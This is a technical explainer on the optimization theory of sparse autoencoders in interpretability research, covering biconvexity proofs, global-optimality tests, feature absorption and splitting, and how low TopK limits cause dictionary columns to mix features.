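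Bach and colleagues tried to get a smaller dictionary from a convex problem by penalizing the squared size of the codes as well as their ℓ1 norm. The exact version was too hard to compute, so they minimized a convex lower bound and then refined the result with a non-convex search, a step known as rounding. The table compares this approach with standard non-convex dictionary learning at removing noise from 200 synthetic data points. It shows how much each method reduced the error relative to a singular value decomposition, the computation behind principal component analysis.

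| True directions | Dimensions | Active per data point | Non-convex | Convex | Convex, then rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 2 | 45.5% | 7.0% | 16.4% |
| 40 | 20 | 2 | 25.4% | 15.6% | 16.7% |
| 40 | 10 | 2 | 7.6% | 9.9% | 10.1% |
| 40 | 20 | 8 | −9.4% | 0.4% | 1.0% |

The non-convex method performed clearly better when the data were very sparse and the true dictionary was not too large. With eight active directions per point, it did worse than the singular value decomposition, and Bach and colleagues attribute this to its local minima. The experiment measured denoising, not whether either method found the true directions, and its largest dictionary had only 40 columns.

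### Testing whether a local optimum is global

The wide problem does provide a test for narrower dictionaries. Let r be the part of an activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. Add a latent with a unit-length column along r, and let it fire on that activation alone with a small value t. The squared error falls by about 2‖r‖t and the penalty rises by λt, so the new latent helps if ‖r‖ is greater than λ/2. Dorrell proves that if a locally optimal solution satisfies

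‖r‖ ≤ λ/2 for every activation,

then it is globally optimal. No extra latent would lower the loss, so one can pad the dictionary with unused latents until the problem becomes convex, and the solution is still a minimum.

In the worked example, the code (0, 0, 1.95, 0) leaves an error of length 0.05, exactly λ/2. If the dictionary had only D₁ and D₂, the best code would be (1.15, 1.55), leaving an error of (0.05, 0.05) with length 0.071. The test would fail, and a new latent along (1, 1) would lower the loss.

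A dictionary also fails the test whenever an activation uses two different columns. At the best code, the dot product of r with each active column is exactly λ/2. A vector of length λ/2 can satisfy this for only one unit-length column, the one it points along, so with two active columns r must be longer. Real SAEs use tens or hundreds of latents per token, so they would fail even if their training had gone perfectly. A dictionary that passes has the lowest loss possible at any width. If it fails, a wider dictionary would have a lower loss, but the current one may still be the best of its size. *Identifying global optimality for dictionary learning* (2016) likewise notes that a solution with no spare capacity may still be a global minimum for its width.

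Haeffele and Vidal generalize the test by adding a latent whose weights are all zero and checking whether the solution is still a local minimum. An ordinary dead latent doesn't work for this test, because small changes to its weights cannot switch it on. Haeffele and Vidal also caution that their results are hard to apply, because many algorithms guarantee only a point with zero slope, and checking that such a point is a local minimum can be difficult.

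### Non-convex problems without spurious minima

Removing the ReLU and the sparsity penalty from an SAE leaves a linear autoencoder with the loss ‖X − DEX‖². This loss is still non-convex because it multiplies E and D. With one dimension, one latent and x = 1, the loss is (1 − de)². The weights d = e = 1 and d = e = −1 both give zero, while their midpoint, d = e = 0, gives 1. The midpoint is a saddle point, where the slope is zero but the loss falls if both weights move slightly in the same direction and rises if they move in opposite directions. Gradient descent from a random start therefore does not get stuck there.

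Zhou and Liang prove that every local minimum of a linear network with one hidden layer is global, whatever the data and the layer sizes. Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019) explain the geometry in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*. With one latent and three-dimensional data, training fits the line through the origin that lies closest to the points. If the data vary by a different amount along each principal direction, the slope is zero only at those three directions. The direction of greatest variation is the minimum, the middle one is a saddle point and the direction of least variation is a maximum. With more latents, some small change in the weights still lowers the loss from every set of directions except the best.

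A linear autoencoder, however, cannot identify individual features. Replacing E with GE and D with DG⁻¹, for any invertible matrix G, leaves the reconstruction unchanged, so training finds the right subspace but not particular directions within it. Kunin and colleagues show that a penalty on the squared weights reduces this freedom to rotations, after which a singular value decomposition of D gives the principal directions. An uneven version of the penalty can fix the directions during training, but *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually* (2020) finds that the weights quickly reach the right subspace and then rotate slowly along a nearly flat valley, so minimizing the loss can take a long time even though it has no spurious minima.

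Matrix completion, the task of filling in a matrix from some of its entries, is another well-behaved non-convex problem. In the simplest case, every entry is known and the matrix is uuᵀ for some unit vector u. The loss for a guess v is ½‖uuᵀ − vvᵀ‖², and its gradient is zero only at v = u, v = −u and v = 0. Both u and −u solve the problem, with a loss of 0. At their midpoint, v = 0, the loss is ½, and any small step toward u or −u lowers it.

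*Matrix Completion has No Spurious Local Minimum* (Ge, Lee and Ma, 2016) extends this result to incomplete data. Its theorem applies to low-rank symmetric matrices that can be written as UUᵀ. It requires that enough randomly chosen entries be visible, that no row of U be too large, and that U stretch different directions by similar amounts. With a penalty on large rows added to the loss, every local minimum then recovers the matrix, and stochastic gradient descent finds one in polynomial time from any starting point. As with the linear autoencoder, U is known only up to a rotation.

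*Factorization Approach for Low-complexity Matrix Completion Problems* (2021) constructs matrix completion problems in which the number of spurious minima grows exponentially with the size of the matrix. A 20 × 20 matrix of rank one can have at least 262,143 spurious minima, counting equivalent solutions as one.

Some dictionary-learning problems have no bad local minima. *Dictionary Identification* (Gribonval and Schnass, 2009) reports two-dimensional experiments with an ℓ1 penalty and a two-column dictionary, in which the only local minima were the true dictionary and the same dictionary with its columns swapped. It also reports that if the true columns are too close together, the true dictionary may not be a local minimum.

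## The proof that the loss is biconvex in pieces

SAE training is non-convex, but once one fixes which latents are on for which inputs, the loss is convex in D for fixed E and convex in E for fixed D. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this result for SAEs, transcoders and crosscoders together in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, which they first posted in December 2025 as *On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* and later revised and retitled. They say earlier theory covered only SAEs with tied weights.

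### What the framework assumes

Tang and colleagues assume that true features generate every activation exactly:

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₙfₙ.

The directions have unit length, the values a₁ to aₙ are never negative, and each value is zero with probability at least 1 − p. The SAE has no biases, and its code is z = σ(Ex), where σ is the sparsity rule. Its loss is the average squared error ‖x − Dz‖², with no penalty.

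In a transcoder the target differs from the input, but the framework requires both to be sums of the same features with the same values. This is a strong assumption because it makes the MLP's output a linear function of the feature values in its input.

The proof also needs one property of the sparsity rule, which is that each latent outputs either zero or its own pre-activation:

zᵢ = 0 or zᵢ = uᵢ.

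ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK all determine which latents are on without changing the values of those latents.

### Biconvex functions

*Biconvex sets and optimization with biconvex functions* (Gorski, Pfeuffer and Klamroth, 2007) defines a function of two blocks of variables as biconvex if it is convex in each block when the other is fixed. The loss of the one-latent linear autoencoder from the previous section, (1 − de)², is a simple example. Fixing e at 2 gives (1 − 2d)², a parabola with its minimum at d = ½, and fixing d at ½ gives (1 − e/2)², a parabola with its minimum at e = 2. Fixing either weight at zero gives a flat line, which is also convex.

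The function is still not convex in both weights together, since it has the saddle point at d = e = 0 described earlier.

### The proof for one activation pattern

Tang and colleagues prove their theorem for a simplified loss that considers each true feature alone:

L̃ = M₁‖f₁ − Dσ(Ef₁)‖² + … + Mₙ‖fₙ − Dσ(Efₙ)‖².

The weight Mⱼ is the probability that feature j is the only active one, multiplied by the average of aⱼ² when it is active. An activation pattern lists, for each latent, each feature that turns it on when that feature appears alone. The proof is restricted to encoders that produce one particular pattern.

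1. If feature j turns on latent i, the latent's value is Eᵢ·fⱼ, where Eᵢ is row i of the encoder. If not, the value is zero. No latent switches on or off within the pattern, so every code is a linear function of E.
2. Fix E. The codes are now constants, and each error fⱼ − Dzⱼ is a constant minus a linear function of D. The squared length of such a vector is convex, as in ordinary least squares.
3. Fix D instead. The reconstruction of fⱼ is the sum of (Eᵢ·fⱼ)Dᵢ over the latents that fⱼ turns on. This is linear in E, so the squared error is convex in E.
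4. L̃ adds these squared errors with positive weights, and such a sum of convex functions is convex.

If D and E both vary, the reconstruction contains products of their entries, so the argument no longer works.

Convexity in E also requires the set of encoders with a given pattern to be convex. Tang and colleagues do not check this, but it is easy to show for ReLU. Latent i is on for feature j if Eᵢ·fⱼ > 0 and off if Eᵢ·fⱼ ≤ 0. Both conditions are linear inequalities in E, so if two encoders satisfy them, every encoder on the line segment between them does too. TopK selection among positive pre-activations adds conditions such as E₃·fⱼ ≥ E₂·fⱼ, which are also linear.

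Suppose there is one ReLU latent, with decoder column (1, 0) and encoder row (e₁, e₂), and two features, f₁ = (1, 0) and f₂ = (0, 1), each with weight 1. The signs of e₁ and e₂ divide the possible encoder rows into four regions.

| Encoder row | Features that turn the latent on | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| e₁ > 0, e₂ > 0 | f₁ and f₂ | (1 − e₁)² + e₂² + 1 |
| e₁ > 0, e₂ ≤ 0 | f₁ | (1 − e₁)² + 1 |
| e₁ ≤ 0, e₂ > 0 | f₂ | e₂² + 2 |
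| e₁ ≤ 0, e₂ ≤ 0 | neither | 2 |

Each of the four formulas is convex, but the loss they define together is not, because setting e₂ = 0 reduces it to 1 plus the earlier non-convex one-latent loss, (1 − ReLU(e₁))².

Some patterns are impossible. In the earlier example of three features 120° apart, the directions sum to zero, so no encoder row can have a positive dot product with all three. The three lines where a dot product is zero divide the plane of possible encoder rows into six wedges. Excluding all-zero rows, which never fire, each latent therefore has six possible patterns, and m latents have 6ᵐ.

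### At the borders between regions

With ReLU, the loss is continuous across a border because a latent's value falls to zero as the encoder approaches the point where the latent switches off, but the slope can change abruptly. In the table, when e₂ ≤ 0 and e₁ rises through zero, the loss is 2 at the border and its slope changes from 0 to −2. With TopK and JumpReLU, the loss can jump, as in the earlier example where the squared error went from 0 to 1.6.

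A function's lowest point within a region may lie on the region's border, with lower values just across that border. *Piecewise convexity of artificial neural networks* (Rister and Rubin, 2016) illustrates this with min(t, t⁴). On the piece from 0 to 1, this function equals t⁴ and is lowest at t = 0, but min(t, t⁴) is negative everywhere to the left of zero.

### How accurate the approximate loss is

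To relate L̃ to the true loss L, Tang and colleagues sort inputs by their number of active features. An input with no active features is the zero vector, which an SAE without biases reconstructs perfectly. If only feature j is active, with strength aⱼ, the code is aⱼ times the code for fⱼ, so the squared error is aⱼ² times the squared error for fⱼ. Together, the inputs with one active feature contribute exactly L̃ to L.

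The approximation leaves out inputs with two or more active features. If features are independent, any given pair is active together with probability at most p². There are fewer than n² pairs, so these inputs have a total probability of at most n²p². If C is the largest squared error on any input, then

|L − L̃| ≤ n²p²C.

This argument works only if features activate independently, a condition Tang and colleagues mention among their limitations but not in their list of formal assumptions. Correlated features can be active together much more often than independent ones. For example, if every "Lily" input also activates a feature for female names, the probability that both features are active equals the probability of "Lily". The argument also fails for JumpReLU, because a feature may pass a fixed threshold at strength 2 but not at strength 1, in which case doubling its strength does not simply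 double its code.

If every feature is active with probability p, the expected number of active features is np, and the bound equals (np)²C. L and L̃ both lie between 0 and C, so they differ by at most C. The bound therefore gives no information once np reaches 1. The table shows how quickly this happens with 1,000 independent features.

| Expected active features, np | Inputs with exactly one | Inputs with two or more | Bound on the difference |
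|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 0.005% | 0.0001C |
| 0.1 | 9.0% | 0.5% | 0.01C |
| 1 | 37% | 26% | C |
| 10 | 0.04% | 99.95% | 100C |

The approximation is very good in the first row, but 99% of the inputs there contain no features. The last row matches Tang and colleagues' synthetic benchmark, which has 1,000 features, each active with probability 0.01. Only about 44 of its 100,000 samples should have exactly one active feature. The benchmark also draws feature strengths from a distribution with no upper limit, so C is infinite unless the reconstruction is perfect.

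Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the bound may become much weaker at the sparsity levels seen in practice. If the number of true features per token is similar to the number of active latents in a typical SAE, language models hardly ever produce the single-feature activations that L̃ describes.

### The same result without the approximation

Biconvexity does not depend on L̃. Rister and Rubin had already shown that the loss of a ReLU network on any finite dataset divides into finitely many pieces, each convex in the weights of any one layer when the others stay fixed. An SAE has two layers, so its loss is biconvex on each piece.

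The proof is the same as before, with data points in place of true features. For each activation xₜ in the dataset, let Sₜ be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every latent that is on and a 0 for every latent that is off. The loss is the average of

‖xₜ − DSₜExₜ‖².

As long as every Sₜ stays fixed, the reconstruction is linear in D for a given E and linear in E for a given D. The argument does not assume that the features are sparse or independent, or that they exist. L̃ is the special case in which the dataset consists of the n feature directions, with weights M₁ to Mₙ. Rister and Rubin's theorem assumes continuous layers, which excludes TopK and JumpReLU, but the algebra within each piece also holds for them.

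The proof also covers biases after one adjustment. The encoder bias c can join E in the same block because the pre-activations are linear in both. However, the encoder computes E(x − b) + c, which multiplies E by the offset b. Replacing c − Eb with a single free bias removes this product, leaves b only in the decoder and gives the same set of possible SAEs.

The exact version has much smaller pieces. In the two-dimensional example, one latent has six wedges when there are three features. With 1,000 activations, all along different lines through the origin, it would have 2,000 wedges, averaging 0.18° wide. For a batch of 4,096 activations and an SAE with 16,384 latents, the pattern has 67 million on/off entries, and changing any one of them moves the SAE into another piece. A single training step could cross many borders, so we can infer little about the path of training from convexity within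 a piece.

The approximate loss L̃ has fewer, larger pieces, and its patterns refer to true features. Tang and colleagues use such patterns to prove that a latent that merges several features can be part of a partial optimum, a solution that no small change to D alone or E alone can improve. That theorem therefore depends on how well L̃ represents the real loss, while biconvexity does not.

### Penalties, unit-length columns and tied weights

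The framework has no sparsity penalty, but adding the usual ones keeps the loss biconvex. In a ReLU SAE the latent values are never negative, so within a region the ℓ1 penalty is linear in E, and it does not depend on D. The version in *Scaling Monosemanticity* multiplies each latent value by the length of its column of D. This penalty is linear in E for a fixed D. For a fixed E, it is a sum of column lengths with non-negative weights, which is convex in D. The JumpReLU penalty counts active latents, so it is constant within a region.

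Requiring every decoder column to have unit length does not change the loss function, but it makes the set of allowed dictionaries non-convex. For example, the columns (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have unit length, but their midpoint (½, ½) has length 0.71. Finding the best D for a given E is therefore not a convex problem under this requirement.

Allowing columns of any length up to one solves this, because a solid ball is convex. In a ReLU SAE with an ℓ1 penalty, the change does not affect the lowest possible loss. Longer columns allow smaller latent values, which lower the penalty, so the best solutions still give every latent that fires a column of length one.

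Tied weights remove the biconvex structure, because E and D are then a single block. With one latent and x = 1, the loss for positive e is (1 − e²)², which is not convex even within one region. The loss is 1 at e = 0 and 0 at e = 1, so convexity would require it to be at most 0.5 at e = ½, but it is about 0.56 there.

### Alternating between encoder and decoder

The natural way to use biconvexity is to optimize D and E in turn. Least squares gives the best D for a fixed E. Finding the best E for that D within the current region is also a convex problem. Repeating these two steps never raises the loss. Rister and Rubin prove that if the loss includes a penalty on the size of the weights, some subsequence of the resulting weights converges. Any such limit in the interior of the region is a partial optimum, and all the limits have the same loss.

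K-SVD and the method of Olshausen and Field also alternate, but between D and freely chosen codes. The second step is harder for an SAE because one encoder matrix has to produce all the codes. Keeping E within its region requires one inequality for each pair of latent and activation, which is 67 million for the batch above.

If the method stays within a region, it also cannot change which latents fire on which inputs. A latent that starts out responding to two unrelated features will still respond to both at the end. A useful version would have to move between regions, and the loss is not guaranteed to be biconvex across their borders.

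The guarantee is not much better than the one for ordinary training. Rister and Rubin show that if gradient descent converges to a point inside a region, that point is a partial optimum of the region. Their proof uses the exact gradient over the whole dataset, so it does not directly cover Adam or random batches. Tang and colleagues suggest that alternating steps might still be faster or lead to better solutions.

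A partial optimum can also be a poor solution. In the example (1 − de)², starting from e = 0.1 and minimizing over d gives d = 10 and a loss of zero in one step. But at the saddle point d = e = 0, changing either weight alone leaves the loss at 1, so the point is a partial optimum even though it is not a local minimum.

Even a true local minimum may be far from the best solution. Rister and Rubin demonstrate this with a single ReLU neuron that predicts ReLU(wx + c) from one number x. One version of their dataset has three points, with targets of 2, ½ and 4 at x = −1, 0 and 1. Two of the local minima are:

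| w | c | Predictions at x = −1, 0, 1 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 0.5 | 2, ½, 0 | 16 |
| 3.5 | 0.5 | 0, ½, 4 | 4 |

In each solution, the neuron fits two points perfectly and is inactive on the third, which therefore provides no gradient. Each solution is the best in its own region, where the loss is convex. Rister and Rubin can make the gap between the two losses arbitrarily large by changing the targets. The example uses a neuron rather than an SAE, but it shows that convexity within every region does not rule out bad local minima.

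### Searching for the global minimum

Some algorithms for biconvex problems can certify a global minimum. Tang and colleagues point to one called GOP, which uses branch and bound. Branch and bound divides the possible values of some variables into parts and calculates a lower bound on the loss in each. It discards any part whose bound is above the best loss found so far, and subdivides the rest. Once every remaining bound is within a chosen tolerance of the best loss found, that loss must be within the same tolerance of the global minimum.

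The running time of branch and bound can grow exponentially with the number of variables. An SAE with 16,384 latents for Gemma 2 2B has about 38 million entries in each matrix, and the search would also have to cover the different activation patterns. Branch and bound might be feasible for toy problems with a few latents, where it could show whether ordinary training had missed the best solution.

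Tang and colleagues list both GOP and alternating convex search as future work, and nobody appears to have published a test of either on SAEs. The closest experiment uses DB-KSVD, a version of K-SVD for large datasets. According to the Stanford AI Lab, it was competitive with SAEs on all six metrics of SAEBench, a benchmark that covers reconstruction, concept detection, absorption and interpretability. Since DB-KSVD and SAE training optimize in very different ways, their similar scores could mean that both come close to the best dictionary available. They could also mean that good and mediocre dictionaries score alike on these metrics. Korznikov and colleagues' results with partly random SAEs make this second explanation hard to dismiss.

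## When the lowest loss itself gives the wrong features

Even an algorithm that always found the global minimum would sometimes miss the true features, because a wrong dictionary can match or beat the true one on both reconstruction error and sparsity.

### Perfect reconstruction without a true feature

Tang and colleagues show that reconstruction alone does not determine the features. Their approximate loss L̃, which considers each true feature by itself, is zero if and only if

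fⱼ = Dσ(Efⱼ) for every feature j.

These equations require the SAE to reconstruct every feature direction, but they don't require any column of D to equal a feature direction. In an experiment with four true features, Tang and colleagues reached a loss of almost zero even though none of the learned directions matched a true feature.

Two perpendicular features, f₁ = (1, 0) and f₂ = (0, 1), are enough to reproduce the problem. Take three ReLU latents without biases, and let each one's encoder row equal its decoder column:

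D₁ = (0.71, 0.71), D₂ = (0.71, −0.71), D₃ = (−0.71, 0.71).

Every column is at least 45° from both features, yet the SAE perfectly reconstructs any non-negative combination of them.

| Activation | Code | Reconstruction | Sum of latent values | Sum with the true dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0.71, 0.71, 0 | (1, 0) | 1.41 | 1 |
| f₂ | 0.71, 0, 0.71 | (0, 1) | 1.41 | 1 |
| f₁ + f₂ | 1.41, 0, 0 | (1, 1) | 1.41 | 2 |

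Tang and colleagues' loss has no sparsity penalty, so it is the same for both dictionaries. With an ℓ1 penalty, the true dictionary has the lower loss if the features mostly occur alone. If they occur together more than about 0.7 times as often as they occur alone, the rotated dictionary has the lower loss.

Tang and colleagues describe the true dictionary as a global minimum of L̃, but their theorem only gives an upper bound on its loss. The bound is n²μ² times the loss of an SAE that always outputs zero, where μ is the largest dot product between two features. Their own benchmark has n = 1,000 and μ = 0.1, so the bound is 10,000 times the loss of that SAE.

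### Feature splitting and absorption

Sparsity causes a different failure when one feature implies another. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied this using a property that is easy to check, the first letter of a word. They asked Gemma 2 2B for the first letters of words, recorded the residual-stream activation at each word, and trained a linear probe for each letter. They looked for matching latents in the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. No SAE had first-letter latents as accurate as the probes.

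One reason was feature splitting, in which several narrow latents replace a general one. An SAE at layer 0 had separate latents for words starting with lowercase "l" and words starting with capital "L". This does little harm, since the two together still identify the letter, and some researchers may want the finer distinction.

Absorption is harder to notice. At layer 3, one latent seemed to represent "starts with S" and had an F1 score of 0.81, but it didn't fire on "short". Another latent, which responds to variants of "short", fired instead. This second latent's decoder column had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

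Chanin and colleagues confirmed that the language model used this contribution. Removing the "short" latent reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than removing any other latent. When they first removed the part of its column that lay along the probe, removing the latent no longer had this effect. The main latent's strongest examples alone would have given no reason to expect a gap at "short".

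To measure how common this is, Chanin and colleagues looked for words that the probe classified correctly but that activated none of the letter's main latents. They counted a word as absorption if one other latent had by far the largest effect on the spelling and its column pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including ReLU and TopK SAEs they trained on other models. Wider and sparser SAEs had more of it. The measure probably undercounts, because it misses cases where several latents share the absorbed feature or the main latent fires weakly. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because attention has moved the first-letter information to another token by then.

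### Why absorption lowers the loss

Chanin and colleagues also reproduced absorption in synthetic data with four perpendicular features and an SAE with four latents. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. They then made one feature, the child, occur only when another, the parent, was present. The parent's latent stopped firing whenever the child was present, and the child's decoder column became a mixture of both features. The SAE had enough latents for every feature, so a lack of capacity did not cause the absorption.

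We can calculate the loss from the frequencies in this experiment. The parent f₁ is active on 25% of inputs and the child f₂ on 5%, always with the parent. Both have strength 1. The table leaves out the slight shrinkage from the penalty.

| | True dictionary | Absorbed dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder columns | f₁ and f₂ | f₁ and (f₁ + f₂)/√2 |
| Code when only the parent is active | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
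| Code when both are active | 1, 1 | 0, 1.41 |
| Squared error | 0 | 0 |
| Average ℓ1 penalty | 0.30λ | 0.27λ |
| Average number of active latents | 0.30 | 0.25 |

The absorbed dictionary reconstructs the data equally well and has a lower penalty, whether the penalty is on the size of the latent values or the number that are nonzero. An ordinary encoder with rows f₁ − f₂ and √2·f₂ can produce this dictionary's codes. The first row gives 1 for the parent alone and 0 for the parent and child together.

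Absorption would not lower the loss if the child often occurred alone, because the two absorbed columns cannot combine with non-negative values to give f₂. The squared error on an input with only the child would be at least ½.

### Is absorption a trap or the optimum?

Tang and colleagues connect absorption to training that gets stuck. They consider a latent that fires for every sub-concept of a parent concept, such as every breed of dog. They prove that if some encoder can produce this pattern, another encoder can make the latent fire for all breeds except one and make a new latent fire for the missing breed.

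The proof shrinks the dog latent's encoder row relative to its threshold. Suppose four breeds have dot products of 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 with the row, and the threshold is 0.5. Scaling the row by 0.8 gives 0.8, 0.72, 0.64 and 0.48, so the latent no longer fires for the fourth breed. A new encoder row pointing along that breed's direction then detects it. The proof works only if the threshold is above zero, as in JumpReLU. In a ReLU SAE without biases, the threshold is zero, so shrinking a row never switches its latent off.

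This shows only that absorption patterns are possible. Training might get stuck in one, because by Tang and colleagues' theorem on merged features, a latent that merges the three remaining breeds can be part of a partial optimum. But the original latent that merges all four can also be part of one, so the argument does not explain why training would move from one pattern to the other.

L̃ is also unreliable for feature hierarchies, because it doesn't account for any feature that never occurs alone, such as the child feature in the synthetic experiment.

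Dorrell reaches a different conclusion for the ℓ1 loss: a "dog" latent and a "labrador" latent that fires only on a subset of the same inputs cannot both appear in any optimal dictionary, even a locally optimal one. A small change to the dictionary shows why. Let latent 1 be "dog" and latent 2 "labrador", with θ the angle between their unit-length columns. Add a little of the dog column to the labrador column, and lower the dog latent's value to compensate:

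D₂ → D₂ + εD₁ and z₁ → z₁ − εz₂.

The reconstruction stays the same. The dog latent's value also stays non-negative for small ε, because that latent is on whenever the labrador latent is. Its penalty falls by λεz₂. The labrador column has become longer by about ε cos θ, so restoring its unit length raises that latent's penalty by λεz₂ cos θ. The net saving is

λεz₂(1 − cos θ),

which is positive unless the two columns are identical. The saving continues until the dog latent reaches zero on some labrador inputs, which is where absorption begins.

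A better optimizer would reduce absorption if it were only a suboptimal solution where training gets stuck, but would make it more complete if it is part of the optimum. The loss calculation and the synthetic experiment both support the explanation that absorption is part of the optimum, at least for strict hierarchies. Tang and colleagues' mechanism could still make it hard for training to leave an absorbed solution after someone changes the loss.

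### Dorrell's condition for an optimal dictionary

The dog and labrador case follows from a more general condition. Let z̄ⱼ be latent j's average value over all activations, and θᵢⱼ the angle between columns i and j. At a local optimum, every latent i that ever fires must satisfy

−(cos θᵢ₁, …, cos θᵢₘ) ∈ conv{(z₁/z̄₁ − 1, …, zₘ/z̄ₘ − 1) : zᵢ = 0}.

The right side uses only the activations on which latent i is off. Each one gives a point in m-dimensional space whose coordinates show how far each latent is above or below its own average, with −1 meaning off. The convex hull of these points, written conv, is the smallest convex set that contains them. The condition requires this set to include the vector of negated cosines between column i and every column in the dictionary.

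For one pair of latents, the condition requires that

1 − cos θᵢⱼ ≤ the largest value of zⱼ/z̄ⱼ while latent i is off.

If j is "labrador" and i is "dog", the right side is zero, so the cosine would have to be 1. Independent features pass easily because each varies over its full range while the other is off. Mutually exclusive categories also pass if their columns are perpendicular and some inputs contain none of the categories.

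Dorrell uses this to explain both splitting and absorption, since each makes latents mutually exclusive. Splitting divides "dog" into one latent per breed, while absorption divides it into a latent for "labrador" and another for "any other dog".

The lowest loss can also give a wrong feature when the dictionary leaves a related one out. If there is a dog latent but no labrador latent, and the labrador feature never occurs without the dog feature, an optimal dog column must include some of the labrador direction, even if the two directions are perpendicular. A narrow dictionary can therefore mix features in one column where a wider one would have split or absorbed the dog feature.

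The ℓ1 loss also distorts features that are active most of the time. Suppose a feature has strength 0, 1 or 2 equally often. One latent with the correct column would have an average value of 1. The SAE could instead set its bias b to strength 1 and use two latents with opposite columns, one for strength 2 and one for strength 0. Their values sum to ⅔ on average, which lowers the penalty by a third. Dorrell finds that when λ is small, a one-dimensional feature needs a pair of opposite latents if it is above its minimum more than half the time. This agrees with what Sun and colleagues had earlier observed in Gemma 2 SAEs, where latents active on 10–50% of inputs tend to come in opposite pairs.

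### Testing the condition on GPT-2

Dorrell checked the pairwise condition on an existing ReLU SAE with 24,576 latents, trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small with the OpenWebText dataset. About 3,700 latents were active on more than 0.5% of a sample of 65,024 tokens. None of their 14 million ordered pairs violated the condition. Including rarer latents raised the number of pairs to 77 million, and still none violated it. Dorrell also found no violations among sets of up to 100 latents, though that search was not exhaustive.

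The same SAE produced no pairwise violations of the condition on English Wikipedia, but it did on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. Dorrell also applied the SAE to other layers of GPT-2 and found 22 violating pairs at layer 6 and 146 at layer 4.

The violations were hierarchies that didn't exist in the training data. For example, one latent responds to foreign words in English text, such as "résumé". In French text it fires almost everywhere, including whenever a latent for words such as "as" and "like" fires, so it looks like that latent's parent. In the training data, the children in such pairs almost always fired while the parent was off. Checking a condition that only an optimal dictionary has to meet can therefore also show that someone is using an SAE on unsuitable data.

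Passing the pairwise test is weak evidence that training reached an optimum, because the condition is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose latent j has strength 1 on 0.5% of tokens and is otherwise off, so its average is 0.005. If it fires even once while latent i is off, then zⱼ/z̄ⱼ = 200, but the condition never requires more than 2. A single noisy token can therefore let the pair pass the test even if the hierarchy is otherwise perfect. The condition also assumes the best possible codes, which a one-pass encoder may be unable to produce.

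### Too few active latents

Limiting each input to k active latents, as TopK does, can also give a wrong dictionary a lower loss than the true one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, prove that if some inputs have more than k active features, the true dictionary is not even a local minimum of the reconstruction error. The proof assumes perpendicular features, one latent per feature, tied weights and no biases.

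Start from the true dictionary, and suppose that features i and j are both active on some input but that only latent i is among the top k. Feature j is then missing from the reconstruction. Now tilt column i slightly toward fⱼ:

Dᵢ = (fᵢ + εfⱼ)/√(1 + ε²).

In the plane of these two features, the squared error on such inputs becomes

(aⱼ − εaᵢ)²/(1 + ε²),

whose slope at ε = 0 is −2aᵢaⱼ. The tilt also causes errors on other inputs, for example when feature i is active without feature j, but these grow only with ε². For a small enough tilt the gain is larger, so gradient descent moves away from the true dictionary.

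The theorem does not give the distance between the minimum and the true dictionary. With k = 1 and two independent features of strengths 2 and 1, each active 10% of the time, the true dictionary has an average squared error of 0.010, all from the 1% of inputs where both features are active. Tilting the stronger feature's column by 3° lowers the error to its minimum of about 0.009. If each feature is active 40% of the time, the best tilt is 12°. The true dictionary is not a local minimum in either case, but a 3° error would hardly matter in practice.

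In a synthetic experiment, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used five features, each active 40% of the time, so two were active on average. They started a BatchTopK SAE at the true dictionary but allowed an average of only 1.8 active latents per input. When one feature was positively correlated with the other four, the dictionary columns for those four each gained a positive component of that feature. When the correlation was negative, they gained a negative component, and with no correlation the columns stayed correct.

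The theorem does not explain why the direction of mixing depends on the sign of the correlation. Because the product aᵢaⱼ is always positive, the theorem implies positive mixing in every case, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso remark that the direction reverses for negatively correlated features. A likely reason is that trained SAEs have biases. A bias can supply the average amount of a missing feature, so tilting a column helps only if the feature is more or less common than usual when that column's latent fires.

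The mixing was severe in a larger experiment with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. When both were limited to five active latents, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73 and the true dictionary had 4.88. Researchers comparing reconstruction error at a given L0, as is usual, would therefore have rejected the true dictionary.

Allowing too few active latents early in training also caused lasting errors. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started with 2 active latents and gradually raised the number to the correct 11, many columns remained wrong. Starting with 20 and lowering the number to 11 gave the true features. They suggest that the first schedule led to a local minimum. If so, the wrong objective early in training caused an optimization failure later.

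Too many active latents can also cause mixing, though more columns stay correct. On Tang and colleagues' synthetic benchmark, where 10 features are active on average, TopK SAEs recovered all the features with k = 32, 94% of them with k = 64 and 87% with k = 128.

### Choosing L0 for a language model

Nobody knows how many features are active in a real activation, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a sign of mixing in the dictionary itself. They measured the average absolute cosine between pairs of decoder columns, because the columns should overlap more if many of them contain the same extra feature. In their synthetic data, this average was lowest at the correct L0.

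They trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, using many L0 limits. In both models the overlap rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers built on a few latents also worked best at an L0 of around 200. Most public SAEs whose L0 they could find were below 100, which suggests that mixed columns are common.

This evidence is weaker than the synthetic results. At one Gemma layer, the overlap barely changed over a wide range of L0, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the measure mainly for ruling out L0 values that are clearly too low. The earlier experiments with partly random SAEs showed that probing accuracy is not a direct test of the features either.

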